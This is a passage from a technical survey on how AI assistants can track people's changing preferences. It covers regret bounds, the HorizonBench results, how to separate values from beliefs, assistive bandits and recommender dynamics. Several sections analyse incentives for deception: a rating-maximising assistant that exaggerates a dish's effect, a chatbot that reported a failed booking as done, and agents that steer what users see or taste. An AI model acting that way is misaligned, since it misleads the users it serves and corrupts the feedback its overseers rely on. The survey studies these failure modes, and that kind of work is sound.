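Unlike a filter, the assistant in this model never has to estimate how long an old preference lasts, because Alice signals her current one every evening. It uses the history only to learn the code. It also sees the true reward after each round, whereas a real assistant would have to rely on something like Alice's ratings. The guarantees hold only if Alice follows her half of the algorithm, which requires her to compute good codes and change them rarely.

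The results also assume that the sequence of preferences, which can follow any pattern, is fixed before play begins and so can't respond to what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the guarantees fail without this assumption. With three possible preferences and two signals, there is always some code that, in hindsight, would have succeeded in at least two thirds of the rounds, because it only has to leave out the rarest preference. But an opponent who sees the history and picks each preference to make the players fail can hold them to a success rate of one half. Regret over T rounds is then at least T/6, so the average per round stays at or above 1/6 however long they play.

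That opponent is a worst case, and a person whose tastes respond to an assistant isn't trying to make it fail. Better guarantees may be possible for milder kinds of active change. The regret formula would still be a poor standard for such cases because, like dynamic regret, it takes the preferences that occurred as given, so an assistant that had used advertising to make Alice permanently prefer burgers would have almost no regret.

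### Whether language models use the updated preference

Language models that act as assistants face a messier version of the filtering problem, because people often mention an event in their lives without saying how it changed what they want. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct frameworks after becoming a chief executive. If she then asks whether being respected matters more than being liked, an assistant that replies with more questions is acting on her old preference because it missed the change.

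Real conversations don't record when or why a preference changed, so Li and colleagues simulated conversations instead. Their program generates a history of a user's preferences and life events, then uses language models to write six months of conversations that fit it. The conversations average about 4,300 turns per user. When an event changes a preference, a conversation mentions the event but not the new preference, although later conversations may express it.

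The test has 4,245 questions about 360 users. Each offers five possible replies, and the model has to pick the one that suits the user now. About 59% of the questions concern a preference that has changed, and the wrong options for these usually include the old preference. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models all got wrong without the user's history. This filter makes the test hard and explains how scores can fall below the 20% expected from random guessing.

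Of the 25 models in the main test, Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 52.8%, and ten scored below 20%. All 25 did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, though by only 2.7 percentage points on average. When they answered wrongly, they chose the old preference 29.2% of the time, only slightly more than the 25% expected if their errors had been spread evenly. Models also did badly when preferences had not changed, so most of their errors have a cause other than the change.

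In a smaller experiment that better isolates the failure to update, Li and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, on 200 questions. With the full history, the models scored 28.5% and 63.5%. The researchers then kept only the conversations about the old preference, the life event and any later expressions of the new preference. The scores did not improve (27.0% and 58.0%), so the length of the history was not the main obstacle. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points.

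Searching the history did not help either. When Claude Opus 4.5 received only the ten turns that best matched the question's wording, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event slightly less often than a random selection would have, because someone describing a new job doesn't mention how they like their questions answered. Searching is a way to find evidence for the filter's update stage, but a life event matters mainly at the prediction stage, where it changes the probability that θ has moved.

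How much an event should change that probability is an empirical question. To set the simulation's parameters, Li and colleagues surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks about their preferences before and after events they had planned. They counted an event as changing preferences if two to five of six related ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale, for any reason. By that standard, 17.5% of events changed preferences, so an assistant that assumed a change after every event would usually be wrong, and keeping the old preference is often reasonable. New preferences are easier to infer in the test questions, because the program designs events to fit them. Three human annotators read the old preference and the conversation about the event, and a majority picked the intended new value in 86.7% of 60 cases.

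The simulated users' preferences change because of events in their lives, never because of what the assistant says. Scoring also uses only the user's current preference, so if an assistant had talked the chief executive out of her taste for Socratic discussion, a direct answer would still count as correct.

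## Telling a change of values from a change of beliefs

The chief executive who stopped wanting Socratic discussion may value it less than she did. Or she may value it as much as ever but think she now has too little time for it to lead her to good decisions. An assistant that tracks only her current θ would answer her the same way in both cases. But if she changed her mind because of a false belief, evidence could change it back, and if the assistant gave her that belief, it deceived her.

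To represent the difference, a modeller can split θ into two parts. Let v(o) be the value that the person places on an outcome o, and let q(o | s, a) be the probability they give to that outcome if the agent takes action a in state s. Their reward for the action is then

R_θ(s, a) = Σ_o q(o | s, a) · v(o).

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, make the same distinction between fundamental preferences, which rank fully specified outcomes, and derived preferences, which rank actions. In standard rational choice theory, new information can change a person's derived preferences, but the fundamental ones stay fixed. Dietrich and List regard this as a gap in the theory and offer a model in which fundamental preferences can change too.

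In Dietrich and List's model, people rank outcomes by the properties they are paying attention to, called *motivationally salient* properties. Suppose someone cares about whether a cake is sweet and whether it is healthy, and gives health more weight. With both properties in mind, they prefer a healthy cake without sugar to a sweet, unhealthy one. If they stop thinking about health, they prefer the sweet one. They have learned nothing about either cake, and the weight they would give each property has not changed. In the formula above, this counts as a change in v, although a reminder might reverse it.

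### A rating that rises from 2 to 8

Suppose Alice's assistant offers her a bean stew that may help her sleep, and better sleep is all she wants from it. She rates the stew 2 in spring and 8 in autumn. At least two accounts fit:

| What changed | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Her belief that the stew works | 0.2 × 10 = 2 | 0.8 × 10 = 8 |
| The value she places on better sleep | 0.5 × 4 = 2 | 0.5 × 16 = 8 |

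Mixtures fit as well. Her belief could have doubled from 0.25 to 0.5 while the value doubled from 8 to 16. More ratings of the same stew would not help, because each rating gives one number and there are two unknowns. Other questions would separate the accounts:

| Question | Answers if her belief changed | Answers if her values changed |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is the stew to work? | 0.2, then 0.8 | 0.5 both times |
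| How would you rate certain better sleep? | 10 both times | 4, then 16 |
| How would you rate a tea that you know works half the time? | 5 both times | 2, then 8 |

New evidence can also help tell the two accounts apart, but only if they predict different ratings once Alice has seen it. If the assistant convinces her in autumn that the stew never works, her rating falls to 0 on either account. If it convinces her that the stew always works, her rating rises to 10 on the first account and 16 on the second.

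All of this depends on what Alice means by her answers. When she says "0.8", she may be expressing enthusiasm instead of a probability. The assistant could offer her a bet on the stew, but her choice reveals her belief only if the prize is worth the same to her whether or not she sleeps well. A rise from 4 to 16 might also mean that she has started using the rating scale more generously. To rule this out, the assistant would have to compare sleep with something that it has reason to think she values as much as before.

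### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Carroll and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that it is impossible in general to learn a person's biases from behaviour. In the proof, behaviour results from two unknowns, a reward function and a *planner*, which is whatever process turns rewards into actions, including any mistakes. For every possible reward function, some planner turns it into the behaviour we observe.

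Suppose Alice orders salad every night. She may like salad and choose well, she may like burgers and always pick the worst option available, or she may not care what she eats and order salad mechanically. All three explanations predict the same orders, so seeing more of them can't rule any explanation out.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that choosing the simplest account of a person's behaviour does not solve this problem, because some absurd accounts are about as simple as an account can be. For example, "she wants to do exactly what she does, and does it perfectly" is hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. A realistic account of her tastes, false beliefs and lapses is likely to be longer, so a preference for simplicity can favour the absurd one.

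A false belief is one way a planner can go wrong, so the proof bears directly on the split between v and q. If Alice switches from salads to burgers, an observer who can attribute any beliefs and values to her can explain the switch by a change in either one alone. To tell which changed, observers need assumptions about how people think, which they can't learn from behaviour. People constantly make such assumptions about each other, for instance that someone who burns a hand on the stove didn't want to burn it.

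### Assumptions that restore an answer

The size of the gap is easy to count in Alice's original dinner problem, where she is either well or sluggish and orders a salad or a burger. Her behaviour amounts to two numbers, which are how often she orders a burger in each state. A full account of it needs nine: four rewards, four beliefs about how likely she is to be well after each dinner in each state, and a discount factor. Rawat and Rust survey the assumptions that researchers use to close such gaps:

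- *Rational expectations.* The person's beliefs match the real probabilities, which the analyst can estimate from data.
- *A known reward.* In professional tennis, a server plausibly earns 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of players' beliefs, researchers could then infer what servers believe about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They attributed poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs.
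- *An anchor action.* The analyst knows the reward for one action in every state. A study of people reading serial fiction set the reward for quitting at 0. If the anchor is wrong, the inferred rewards will be wrong too, even if they fit the behaviour perfectly.
- *Two environments.* The analyst watches the same person in two settings where actions have sufficiently different consequences. If the person's beliefs about both settings are known, this determines the rewards up to a constant.

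Each of the first two assumptions allows only one explanation for a change in behavior. Suppose Alice's orders change while the real effects of the dinners stay the same. An analyst who assumes rational expectations has to conclude that her values changed, while one who assumes a known reward has to conclude that her beliefs changed. Rawat and Rust add that methods that never estimate the transition probabilities still implicitly assume rational expectations.

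A wrong account of a person's values can predict her choices perfectly until her beliefs change. When Alice is well and plans with γ = 0.9, her immediate reward is 2 higher for a burger than for a salad, but the salad's overall value is 0.7 higher because burgers make her sluggish. On another account, she dislikes burgers, with a reward of −0.7 for a burger and 0 for a salad in either state. Both accounts predict the same orders. Suppose she then reads that burgers have no effect on her health, and believes it. The first account predicts that she will prefer burgers by 2, and the second that she will still prefer salads by 0.7. Her next orders would show which account was right, provided the observer knows that she believed what she read and that her values stayed the same.

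### Inferring beliefs and biases together

An observer can also specify the kinds of mistakes people make, then infer values and mistakes together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) does this for simulated people choosing where to eat. The map has a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut shop. A person may have false beliefs about which places are open. They may also discount a reward at delay d by a factor of 1/(1 + kd), which produces the same kind of reversals as quasi-hyperbolic discounting. They may or may not foresee those reversals. Starting from uniform priors over all of these features, a program infers which combinations best explain a person's path through the streets.

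Suppose someone goes to the vegetarian café by a long route that passes the noodle shop, which is closed. They may have been avoiding the donut shop on the shorter route because they knew they would give in, or they may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. The program keeps both possibilities and works out how its inferences about the person's beliefs and preferences depend on each other. If the person was confident that the noodle shop was open, they probably like noodles, but if they knew it was closed, we can't tell from the path whether they do. Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same path, and the three most common kinds of explanation were the three that the program ranked highest.

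In another test, the person ate donuts on two occasions and took the long route to the café on a third. The program gave a 59% probability that the person preferred the café, whereas a version that did not model present bias inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 human judges, 54% chose the café, but the margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the judges may have been evenly split. The program's 59% rises if its priors make erratic behaviour less likely.

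The comparison with human judges tests whether the program's inferences from behaviour match people's, but not whether either set of inferences is correct, because the diner is imaginary. Evans and colleagues also assume that the diner's values stay fixed across the three occasions. If values could change, a taste for donuts that came and went would explain the same meals without present bias.

### Choices between records of what happened

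Inverse reinforcement learning observes only what a person does. Showing someone two short records of an agent's behaviour and asking which they prefer can reveal more, because the records include the results of the actions. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, assume that the person scores a record as

r(s₀, a₀) + … + r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + V(s_T).

Here r is the reward for each recorded step, and V(s_T) is the reward the person expects after the record ends. V depends on the person's beliefs, which may be false.

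In the paper's example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure on a grid quickly. They prefer a record in which the robot moves to the left edge, because they think that a robot leaving on the left will reappear on the right, next to the treasure. In fact there is a wall. An earlier method assumes that the person judges each move by how much it helps in the real grid, so it infers that they want the robot at the left edge. A method that learns r and V separately can give the left edge a high V and leave r correct.

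Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works under two conditions. First, some reward function must represent the person's preferences over whole futures. Second, the person must prefer whichever of two records has the imagined continuation they like better, and the starting point must have no lasting effect on how often each state occurs in those continuations. Then, if r and V fit all of the person's preferences between records, r is correct even if the person's beliefs are false. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's result because the second condition excludes planners such as one that always chooses the worst option.

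In a simulation, two people wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid, but only one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, far more than anyone would make for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was faster when both records ended in the same state, because V then cancels out.

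The same cancellation could help detect change over time. The assistant could ask Alice in spring and again in autumn to compare weeks of dinners that leave her in the same health. She expects the same future after either week, so under this model a stable change in her answers means that her values have changed. If those answers stay the same but she changes how she compares weeks that leave her in different health, her beliefs have changed.

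The test would fail if Alice cared about something the records leave out, such as the state of her arteries, because her beliefs about it would then affect r as well as V. Marklund and Van Roy acknowledge that defining reward on observed states is a strong assumption. Their method also fails if people judge each step by how much it would help if their false beliefs were true, because those beliefs then affect the score of every step and therefore r.

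### Beliefs about what the agent can do

People who give feedback also have beliefs about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer, safer one. Someone who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the short road. If the car actually drives badly, training it on that preference may cause it to drive off the cliff.

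In their model, the person judges each action by comparing it with the average result of a policy they imagine the car following. The ideal beliefs are those that would lead to the best trained policy. Suppose a person's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by δ. In a simplified setting with noiseless preferences and a separate choice for every state, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected discounted reward. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can therefore reduce that reward by up to 10.

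Dandekar and colleagues tested the idea in a grid with cliffs, where the agent took random actions 0%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. Simulated labellers gave preferences based on what they assumed this rate to be. Correct assumptions produced the best agent at three of the four rates. At 50%, the average return was −7.36 when the labeller knew the rate and −8.45 when the labeller assumed no random actions. The exception was 10%, where assuming no random actions gave a higher average return (3.11) than knowing the rate (1.47).

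They also ran an experiment in which participants compared 15 pairs of video clips of legal driving, with one clip faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Of 259 people recruited, 146 passed the quality checks. The analysis used 46 from each group and counted only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Those who had seen the crash favoured the cautious clips more than those who had seen good driving did (p = 0.015), though the effect was small (Cliff's delta 0.31). The group without a video did not differ significantly from either.

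A standard reward-learning method would infer that the two groups value speed and safety differently. But the researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the groups probably started with similar values and the video caused the difference. The participants' comments suggest that the video changed their beliefs about the car. When asked what skills the car should learn, those who had seen the crash wrote comments that a language model scored as showing more concern about safety.

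But a crash also draws attention to danger. In Dietrich and List's model, this alone could make people prefer caution, even if their opinion of the car stayed the same. An additional group that watched a crash involving a different car would help separate the two explanations.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers clips of the agent's current behaviour before asking for their preferences. They consider this legitimate calibration if the clips are representative, and manipulation if someone selects them to hide the agent's failures.

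### Scoring under corrected beliefs

The split between values and beliefs affects what an agent gains from lying. Suppose better sleep is worth 10 to Alice, the stew improves her sleep 20% of the time, and another dinner is worth 5 to her. If the assistant describes the stew honestly, she rates it 2, so the other dinner is better. If the assistant convinces her that the stew works 80% of the time, she rates it 8. An assistant that maximises her ratings will therefore lie and serve the stew, even if it knows her values perfectly.

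An agent can produce the same kind of error by controlling what the person sees. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) studies feedback from people who see only part of an agent's behaviour. In Marklund and Van Roy's summary, the agent may then have an incentive to make the visible part look good while what actually happens is bad. A simple case is the chatbot that learned to report a booking after its booking tool had failed, because its users were rating a trip that had not been booked.

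Carroll and colleagues suggest an objective that scores every step as the person would evaluate it with correct beliefs. In the formula for R_θ, this means replacing q with the true probabilities and keeping v:

| What the assistant does | Alice's rating | Score under correct beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Serves the stew and describes it honestly | 2 | 2 |
| Serves the stew and exaggerates its effect | 8 | 2 |
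| Serves the other dinner | 5 | 5 |

The assistant no longer gains by exaggerating, and it serves the other dinner. But someone has to supply the true probabilities. A medical trial might provide them for the stew. For religious practice or political news, people disagree about what is true, and whoever sets the standard decides which of them the agent should treat as mistaken. If the agent's own estimates are the standard, its errors count as facts, and it may gain by choosing evidence that favours whatever is easy to provide.

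Correcting beliefs also leaves other incentives in place. Suppose the assistant describes the stew honestly but persuades Alice to care four times as much about sleep, so that better sleep is worth 40 to her. The stew's corrected score rises from 0.2 × 10 = 2 to 0.2 × 40 = 8, because the persuasion changed v. If the reward-learning method wrongly classifies a false belief as a value, the belief goes uncorrected and the agent can gain from deception again.

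Even if the split between values and beliefs is perfect, the objective can reward some lies. If Alice orders her own dinner and wrongly prefers the stew, the assistant can raise its corrected score from 2 to 5 by falsely telling her that the stew is unsafe. The lie leads her to the dinner she would choose if she knew the facts, so the objective rewards it unless her values include not being lied to. Kanwal and Tran's epistemic integrity limit could rule out the lie directly if the false belief shapes her preferences.

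The effect of correcting Bob's beliefs depends on why he changed. If influenced Bob wants conspiracy theories only because he thinks they are true, then with correct beliefs he may agree with natural Bob, which would remove the normative ambiguity. If he has also come to enjoy the company of other believers, part of the disagreement is about values and will remain after his beliefs are corrected.

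### Hunger and mood

A change in hunger does not fit well as either a change of values or a change of beliefs. Alice wants breakfast at eight, eats it, and no longer wants it at nine. She has not learned anything about breakfast, and her values have not changed in any lasting way.

If the reward-learning method can detect hunger, the modeller can add hunger to the world state, so that breakfast is worth 5 when Alice is hungry and −1 when she is full. A single reward function then covers both times, provided that Alice accepts it both when hungry and when full. The assistant can check this by asking her after breakfast what she will want tomorrow morning.

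The same solution doesn't work for Diana and her personal trainer. Adding tiredness to the world state records which condition she is in, but tired Diana and energised Diana still disagree about whether the trainer should nudge her when she is tired.

Moods can also change beliefs and values together. Someone in a low mood may rate an evening with friends 2 instead of 8 because they expect not to enjoy it, or because enjoyment matters less to them at the moment. If they expect not to enjoy it but usually do enjoy such evenings, scoring under correct beliefs would raise the rating. If enjoyment matters less to them, there is no false belief to correct. Asking them separately what they expect and how much enjoyment matters to them may not help much, because the mood can affect both answers.

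Designers could try to avoid the problem by using the evaluations people would give in some standard mood. The philosopher Richard Brandt, whom Carroll and colleagues quote, described an ideal observer as calm as well as fully informed. Calm may be a good standard for judging a purchase made in anger. But someone grieving a death may fully understand the facts, and what they would want if calm may be a poor guide to how an assistant should treat them that week.

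## People who are still learning what they like

Someone who is calm and knows the ingredients of a dish can still misjudge it because they have never tasted it. Alice may rate curry 3 before her first plate and 6 after her third. She may have liked curry all along and only found out by eating it, in which case her tastes didn't change.

A model of this case needs two variables: Alice's fixed taste θ, which determines how much she enjoys each dish, and her estimate m_t of that enjoyment after t plates. The full state is (s, θ, m_t). Alice knows m_t but not θ, and the agent sees neither. Since she chooses by m_t, a reward-learning method applied to her choices returns m_t. Under Carroll and colleagues' operational definition, her reward function therefore changes as she learns, although her taste stays the same.

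Suppose curry is worth 7 to Alice, but she expects 3 and gives that guess as much weight as one plate of experience. She already knows that noodles are worth 5. If her assistant serves her curry three times, her running average rises from 3 to 5, 5.67 and then 6, so she prefers curry after the second plate. Another Alice, who really does value curry at 3 at first and whose taste rises through the same numbers as she gets used to the spices, would place the same orders.

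The choice of objective depends on whether Alice is discovering her taste or her taste is changing. If she is discovering it, her first ratings were mistakes, and an agent that scores every dinner by them will keep serving noodles. If it is changing, each rating was right when she gave it, and the designers still have to decide which ratings to use. They may also be tempted to describe any change their system causes as self-discovery.

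### The assistive multi-armed bandit

The *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines, is a standard model of learning by trial. In each round a learner picks one of several "arms", each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. The learner's regret is measured against choosing the best arm every time. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, place an agent between the person and the arms. Each round has three steps:

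1. The person suggests an arm, based on the arms pulled so far and their rewards.
2. The agent sees the suggestion and pulls an arm, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees which arm the agent pulled and receives the reward, which the agent never sees.

In an assistance game, the person knows θ from the start. Here the agent must infer from the person's suggestions what they have experienced so far, and its own choices determine what they experience next. *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021) describes a recommender in the same position. It observes whether users accept or reject each item, but not how much they enjoyed it.

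Helping someone who already knows their preferences is easy in this model. If the person suggests the best arm more often than any other, the agent can pull whichever arm they have suggested most, and its total regret stays bounded however long it plays. For example, if Alice suggests the better of two dishes 60% of the time, the expected total loss never exceeds about 50 times the difference in reward between them. In an ordinary bandit, regret grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds.

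The same agent can fail a person who is still learning. Suppose Alice always suggests the dish with the best average so far, and her first plate of curry is bad by chance. She suggests noodles, the agent serves noodles, and she never gets the evidence that would correct her. Chan and colleagues prove that such a pair can keep choosing the worse dish forever. They propose that the agent serve every dish from time to time, at a falling rate, and otherwise serve the one she has suggested most. The average regret then goes to zero if she suggests the dish with the best average so far more often than any other.

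A person who learns badly alone can be very easy to help. Suppose each reward is either 0 or 1, and the person follows *win-stay-lose-shift*, suggesting the last arm again after a 1 and a random different arm after a 0. Alone, this person never settles on the best arm, and their regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. But the agent can infer the last reward exactly from each suggestion, so it can run the best available bandit strategy as if it saw the rewards itself.

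More generally, the information in the suggestions limits how well the agent can do. If the agent picks a wrong arm with probability at most f in some round, the suggestions up to that round must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits about which of the N arms is best. With 1,024 dishes and an error rate of 10%, that is at least 8 bits.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people, four arms and 50 rounds. They trained a neural network to assist each kind of learner, and also paired the learners with a network trained for someone who already knows the best arm and picks at random 10% of the time. Assistance changed the total reward as follows:

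| How the person learns | Agent trained for this learner | Agent trained for someone who knows the best arm |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm with the probability that it is best (Thompson sampling) | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours arms that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal strategy (Gittins index) | −0.71 | −1.50 |

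With the right assistant, the win-stay-lose-shift learner had a regret of 3.5, almost as low as the best unassisted learner's 3.2. The near-optimal learner did slightly worse with help because the training only approximated the best assistant.

The advantage of win-stay-lose-shift depends on whether the agent can overrule the person's suggestions. The strategy became less attractive when the person's choices always took effect, because each signal then used up a real pull. In another variant, the agent had to decide each round whether to pull an arm or let the person pull one. It learned to try the arms on the person's behalf first, then watch what the person chose, and then pull the arm it estimated was best.

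### What a learner's choices reveal

A learner can also be more informative than an expert to an agent that only watches. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, give an example with two buttons. One usually delivers an apple and the other usually a banana, but with probability ε the machine swaps them. At ε = 0.5 the buttons do the same thing, so someone who knows this has no reason to prefer either, and an observer can't tell from their choices which fruit they like. A learner who presses a button and gets an apple becomes more likely to press it again if they like apples and less likely if they don't. An observer who sees the fruit can infer the preference from this change, whatever the value of ε.

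In a five-by-five grid with two reward squares, learners could reveal more about the reward than a fixed, noisily rational demonstrator when choices were noisy (β = 2), but less when choices were more reliable (β = 10).

An observer who mistook a learner for a fixed demonstrator, or the reverse, gained almost nothing from the demonstrations. The grid had 25 possible reward functions, so the observer started with a 4% probability on the right one, and 181 demonstrations barely raised it. Getting the details of the learning rule wrong did much less harm. When the learner's rule had a setting of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, observers who assumed anything from 0 to 0.8 still put at least 20% probability on the right reward function. Giles and Chan see this as a reason to let people practise before collecting demonstrations from them. They tested only simulated learners, so it is still unknown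 how well any of these rules describes real people.

How much an observer can learn also depends on how long the person keeps trying inferior options. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) proves that the error in estimating an option's reward shrinks, at best, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of times the person tries it. Efficient learners soon try bad options only rarely. Suppose the number of times Alice tries an inferior dish grows with the logarithm of the number of dinners she has eaten. Halving the smallest possible error after 100 dinners would take four times as many tries of that dish, which she would reach only after 100 million dinners.

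What Alice tries must also depend on the rewards she has had so far. Someone who samples dishes at random for a fixed period and then commits to the favourite reveals which dish they liked most, but not how much more they liked it. If Alice drops each dish once she is confident that it is worse, how soon she drops it indicates how much worse it is.

An observer could try to infer Alice's current estimates instead of her true taste. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, recover the gaps between a learner's estimates from how often the learner picks each option. This works only while the learner is still exploring, because once she almost always picks the same option, a tiny error in the observed frequency becomes a large error in the gap. In the Boltzmann model with β = 1, for example, Alice picks noodles 99% of the time if she rates them 4.6 above curry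 and 99.9% of the time if the gap is 6.9. One of their simulations estimated the frequencies from batches of 500 to 2,000 choices, with no learning within a batch, which is more data than most diners would supply.

### Guarantees and impossibility results

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study what a predictor can infer by watching one learner's actions without seeing the rewards. They consider two kinds of learner.

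A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round goes to zero. The predictor can find good actions for such a learner by always naming the learner's previous action as the best one. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's total regret after T rounds is at most f(T), the predictor's total regret is at most 1 + f(T). With S states, the predictor names the learner's last action in each state, and the bound becomes S + f(T).

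However, the predictor can't recover the rest of the reward function. Suppose Alice orders noodles every night. She has no regret whether noodles are the only dish she likes or she likes every dish equally. Any guess the predictor makes will be far from the truth in at least one of these cases, and observing more dinners won't help. If the restaurant runs out of noodles, the predictor can't determine what to serve instead.

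A *Boltzmann* learner makes Boltzmann-rational choices based on their current estimate of the reward, which approaches the true reward over time. Even after learning everything, they still sometimes choose worse dishes, and how often they do so reveals the gaps between the rewards, as with Alice's burgers and salads.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a predictor that infers rewards from these frequencies eventually learns the whole reward function, up to a constant. If the learner's total error grows no faster than √T, the predictor's grows only slightly faster than √T, so its average error goes to zero. The predictor must know β, and its error bound is large if the learner rarely picks one of the actions. They conjecture that a predictor could also match the learner's eventual choice probabilities with small total error.

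Both models assume there is a fixed reward function to discover. If a person's taste is changing, the models will still produce an estimate, but there may be no single reward function for it to match.

### Three tests for discovery

Three features might distinguish discovering a taste from changing it. If a person is discovering a fixed taste, their estimate of what they like should settle as they gain experience. They should keep what they learned when the experience stops, whereas an acquired taste may fade. They should also reach the same estimate if the same experiences come in a different order.

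We can try these tests on three versions of Alice, who all start by valuing curry at 3. The first is discovering that it is worth 7 to her. The second acquires a taste that fades. Each plate moves her value halfway to 7, and each dinner without curry moves it halfway back to 3. The third acquires the taste in the same way but never loses it.

| Experience | Discovery | Fading taste | Lasting taste |
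|---|---|---|---|
| Curry every night for years | near 7 | near 7 | near 7 |
| Four curries, then four dinners of noodles | 6.2 | 3.23 | 6.75 |
| Four dinners of noodles, then four curries | 6.2 | 6.75 | 6.75 |

Convergence doesn't distinguish the three cases. The reversibility and order tests both detect the fading taste, but the lasting taste passes every test even though it is a change rather than a discovery. Failing a test is therefore evidence against discovery, but passing them all doesn't establish it.

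These tests can also reject real discovery, for example if Alice forgets what curry was like. Order matters too if plates vary in quality and she decides when to stop. Suppose one plate is worth 1 and another 13. If she eats the bad one first, her estimate falls to 2 and she may never order the second. If she eats the good one first, her estimate rises to 8 and she continues. The order test therefore requires her to finish the same set of plates each time.

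Asking Alice how much she enjoyed each plate would help show whether she is discovering a lasting taste or acquiring one. If she is discovering it, her first plate is already worth 7 to her, which is a pleasant surprise. If she is acquiring it, the first plate is worth about 3, as she expected. This method assumes that she reports honestly and that her expectations don't affect what she tastes.

### When the agent chooses the experiences

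An agent that controls Alice's dinners can make her settle on a wrong estimate of what she likes. The simplest way is never to serve curry, so that her estimate of it stays at 3. A subtler way is to combine dishes. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer with fixed tastes who learns from how much she enjoys whole bundles of goods. Suppose Alice underrates curry by 4 and overrates dumplings by 4. If the agent always serves them together in equal portions, each meal is on average as good as she expects, so she has no reason to revise either estimate.

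Other proportions can make her errors worse. With somewhat more curry on the plate, the meal is better than she expected, so she may raise her estimates of both dishes and overrate dumplings even more. A provider who doesn't know what her errors are can still slow her learning by repeating the combinations she has eaten most often.

The reversibility test requires the agent to stop influencing the person, which it may never do. Bob, for instance, returns to his natural state one step after the agent stops influencing him, so his taste for conspiracy theories would fail the test. But if the agent influences him at every step, the taste lasts throughout the record.

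The agent can pass the order test by choosing which experiences to include. If the agent serves Alice only curries worth 13 to her, her estimate rises to 11 after four plates, whatever their order, even though the average curry is worth 7 to her.

Armstrong and colleagues' notion of an uninfluenceable learning process gives a stricter criterion than any of these tests. If the agent's target is θ, and θ is fixed, its choice of dinners affects only the evidence it gets. If the target is Alice's estimate, the agent partly determines the target by deciding what she eats. But designers can make θ the target only if they already have reason to think it is fixed, which the tests were supposed to show.

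Designers could take some of the choices away from the agent, for example by drawing the menu at random on some evenings. Della Lena and colleagues find that a consumer learns fastest when she tries each good by itself and equally often, so such a menu should offer single dishes. If Alice is still discovering what she likes, this would protect her from a biased selection. But if eating curry gives her a lasting taste for it, the random menu will also change her preferences.

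## Estimating how preferences move from interaction data

If an assistant draws some of Alice's menus at random, its designers can see how her orders change after dinners it would not have chosen. They need such data to estimate the reward functions R_θ and the transition function T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of a DR-MDP. Usually they have a log of what the system showed and what people chose, which does not include θ.

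### Two steps, if someone can observe θ

In an appendix to their DR-MDP paper, Carroll and colleagues outline a procedure:

1. For each θ, gather the people who currently have that θ and apply a reward-learning method to all of them together. This gives an estimate of R_θ.
2. Collect many trajectories that record θ at every step, and fit the transition function to them.

For Bob's platform, the operator would sort users into natural and influenced groups, learn each group's scores for the two actions, and count transitions between the groups. If 900 of 1,000 natural users become influenced after seeing a conspiracy theory, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.9.

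Pooling people in this way assumes that two people with the same θ respond to an action with the same probabilities. Suppose half of all natural users believe any conspiracy theory they see and the other half never do. If each user sees one, the pooled estimate is that an exposure has a 50% chance of making a natural user believe. The fitted model then predicts that only 12.5% of users will stay natural through three exposures, when half will. The operator could fix this by making gullibility part of θ, but gullible and sceptical users look alike until they see a conspiracy theory, so the new θ is harder to observe.

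The people in step 1 must also include every θ, and the trajectories in step 2 must include every kind of transition. A platform that has never shown conspiracy theories may have no influenced users to learn from and no record of how users become influenced. R_θ must also score situations that people with that θ rarely meet. If only believers join a certain forum, natural Bob's clicks won't show what he thinks of it, so someone has to ask him.

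The most demanding assumption is that θ is observable. The operator has to know which people share a θ before learning the reward functions that distinguish one θ from another.

### Inferring θ from slates and choices

The 2022 recommender study by Carroll and colleagues does without an observed θ, but it assumes that the modeller knows how preferences produce choices. Each user's preference u is a direction on a circle, and so is each item x. The item's value to the user is u · x, which is 1 when the directions match and −1 when they are opposite. The recommender shows a mixture of items, called a slate, and the user picks an item with probability proportional to

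(share of x in the slate) × exp(β · u · x).

This is Boltzmann-rational choice, adjusted for how much of each item is on offer.

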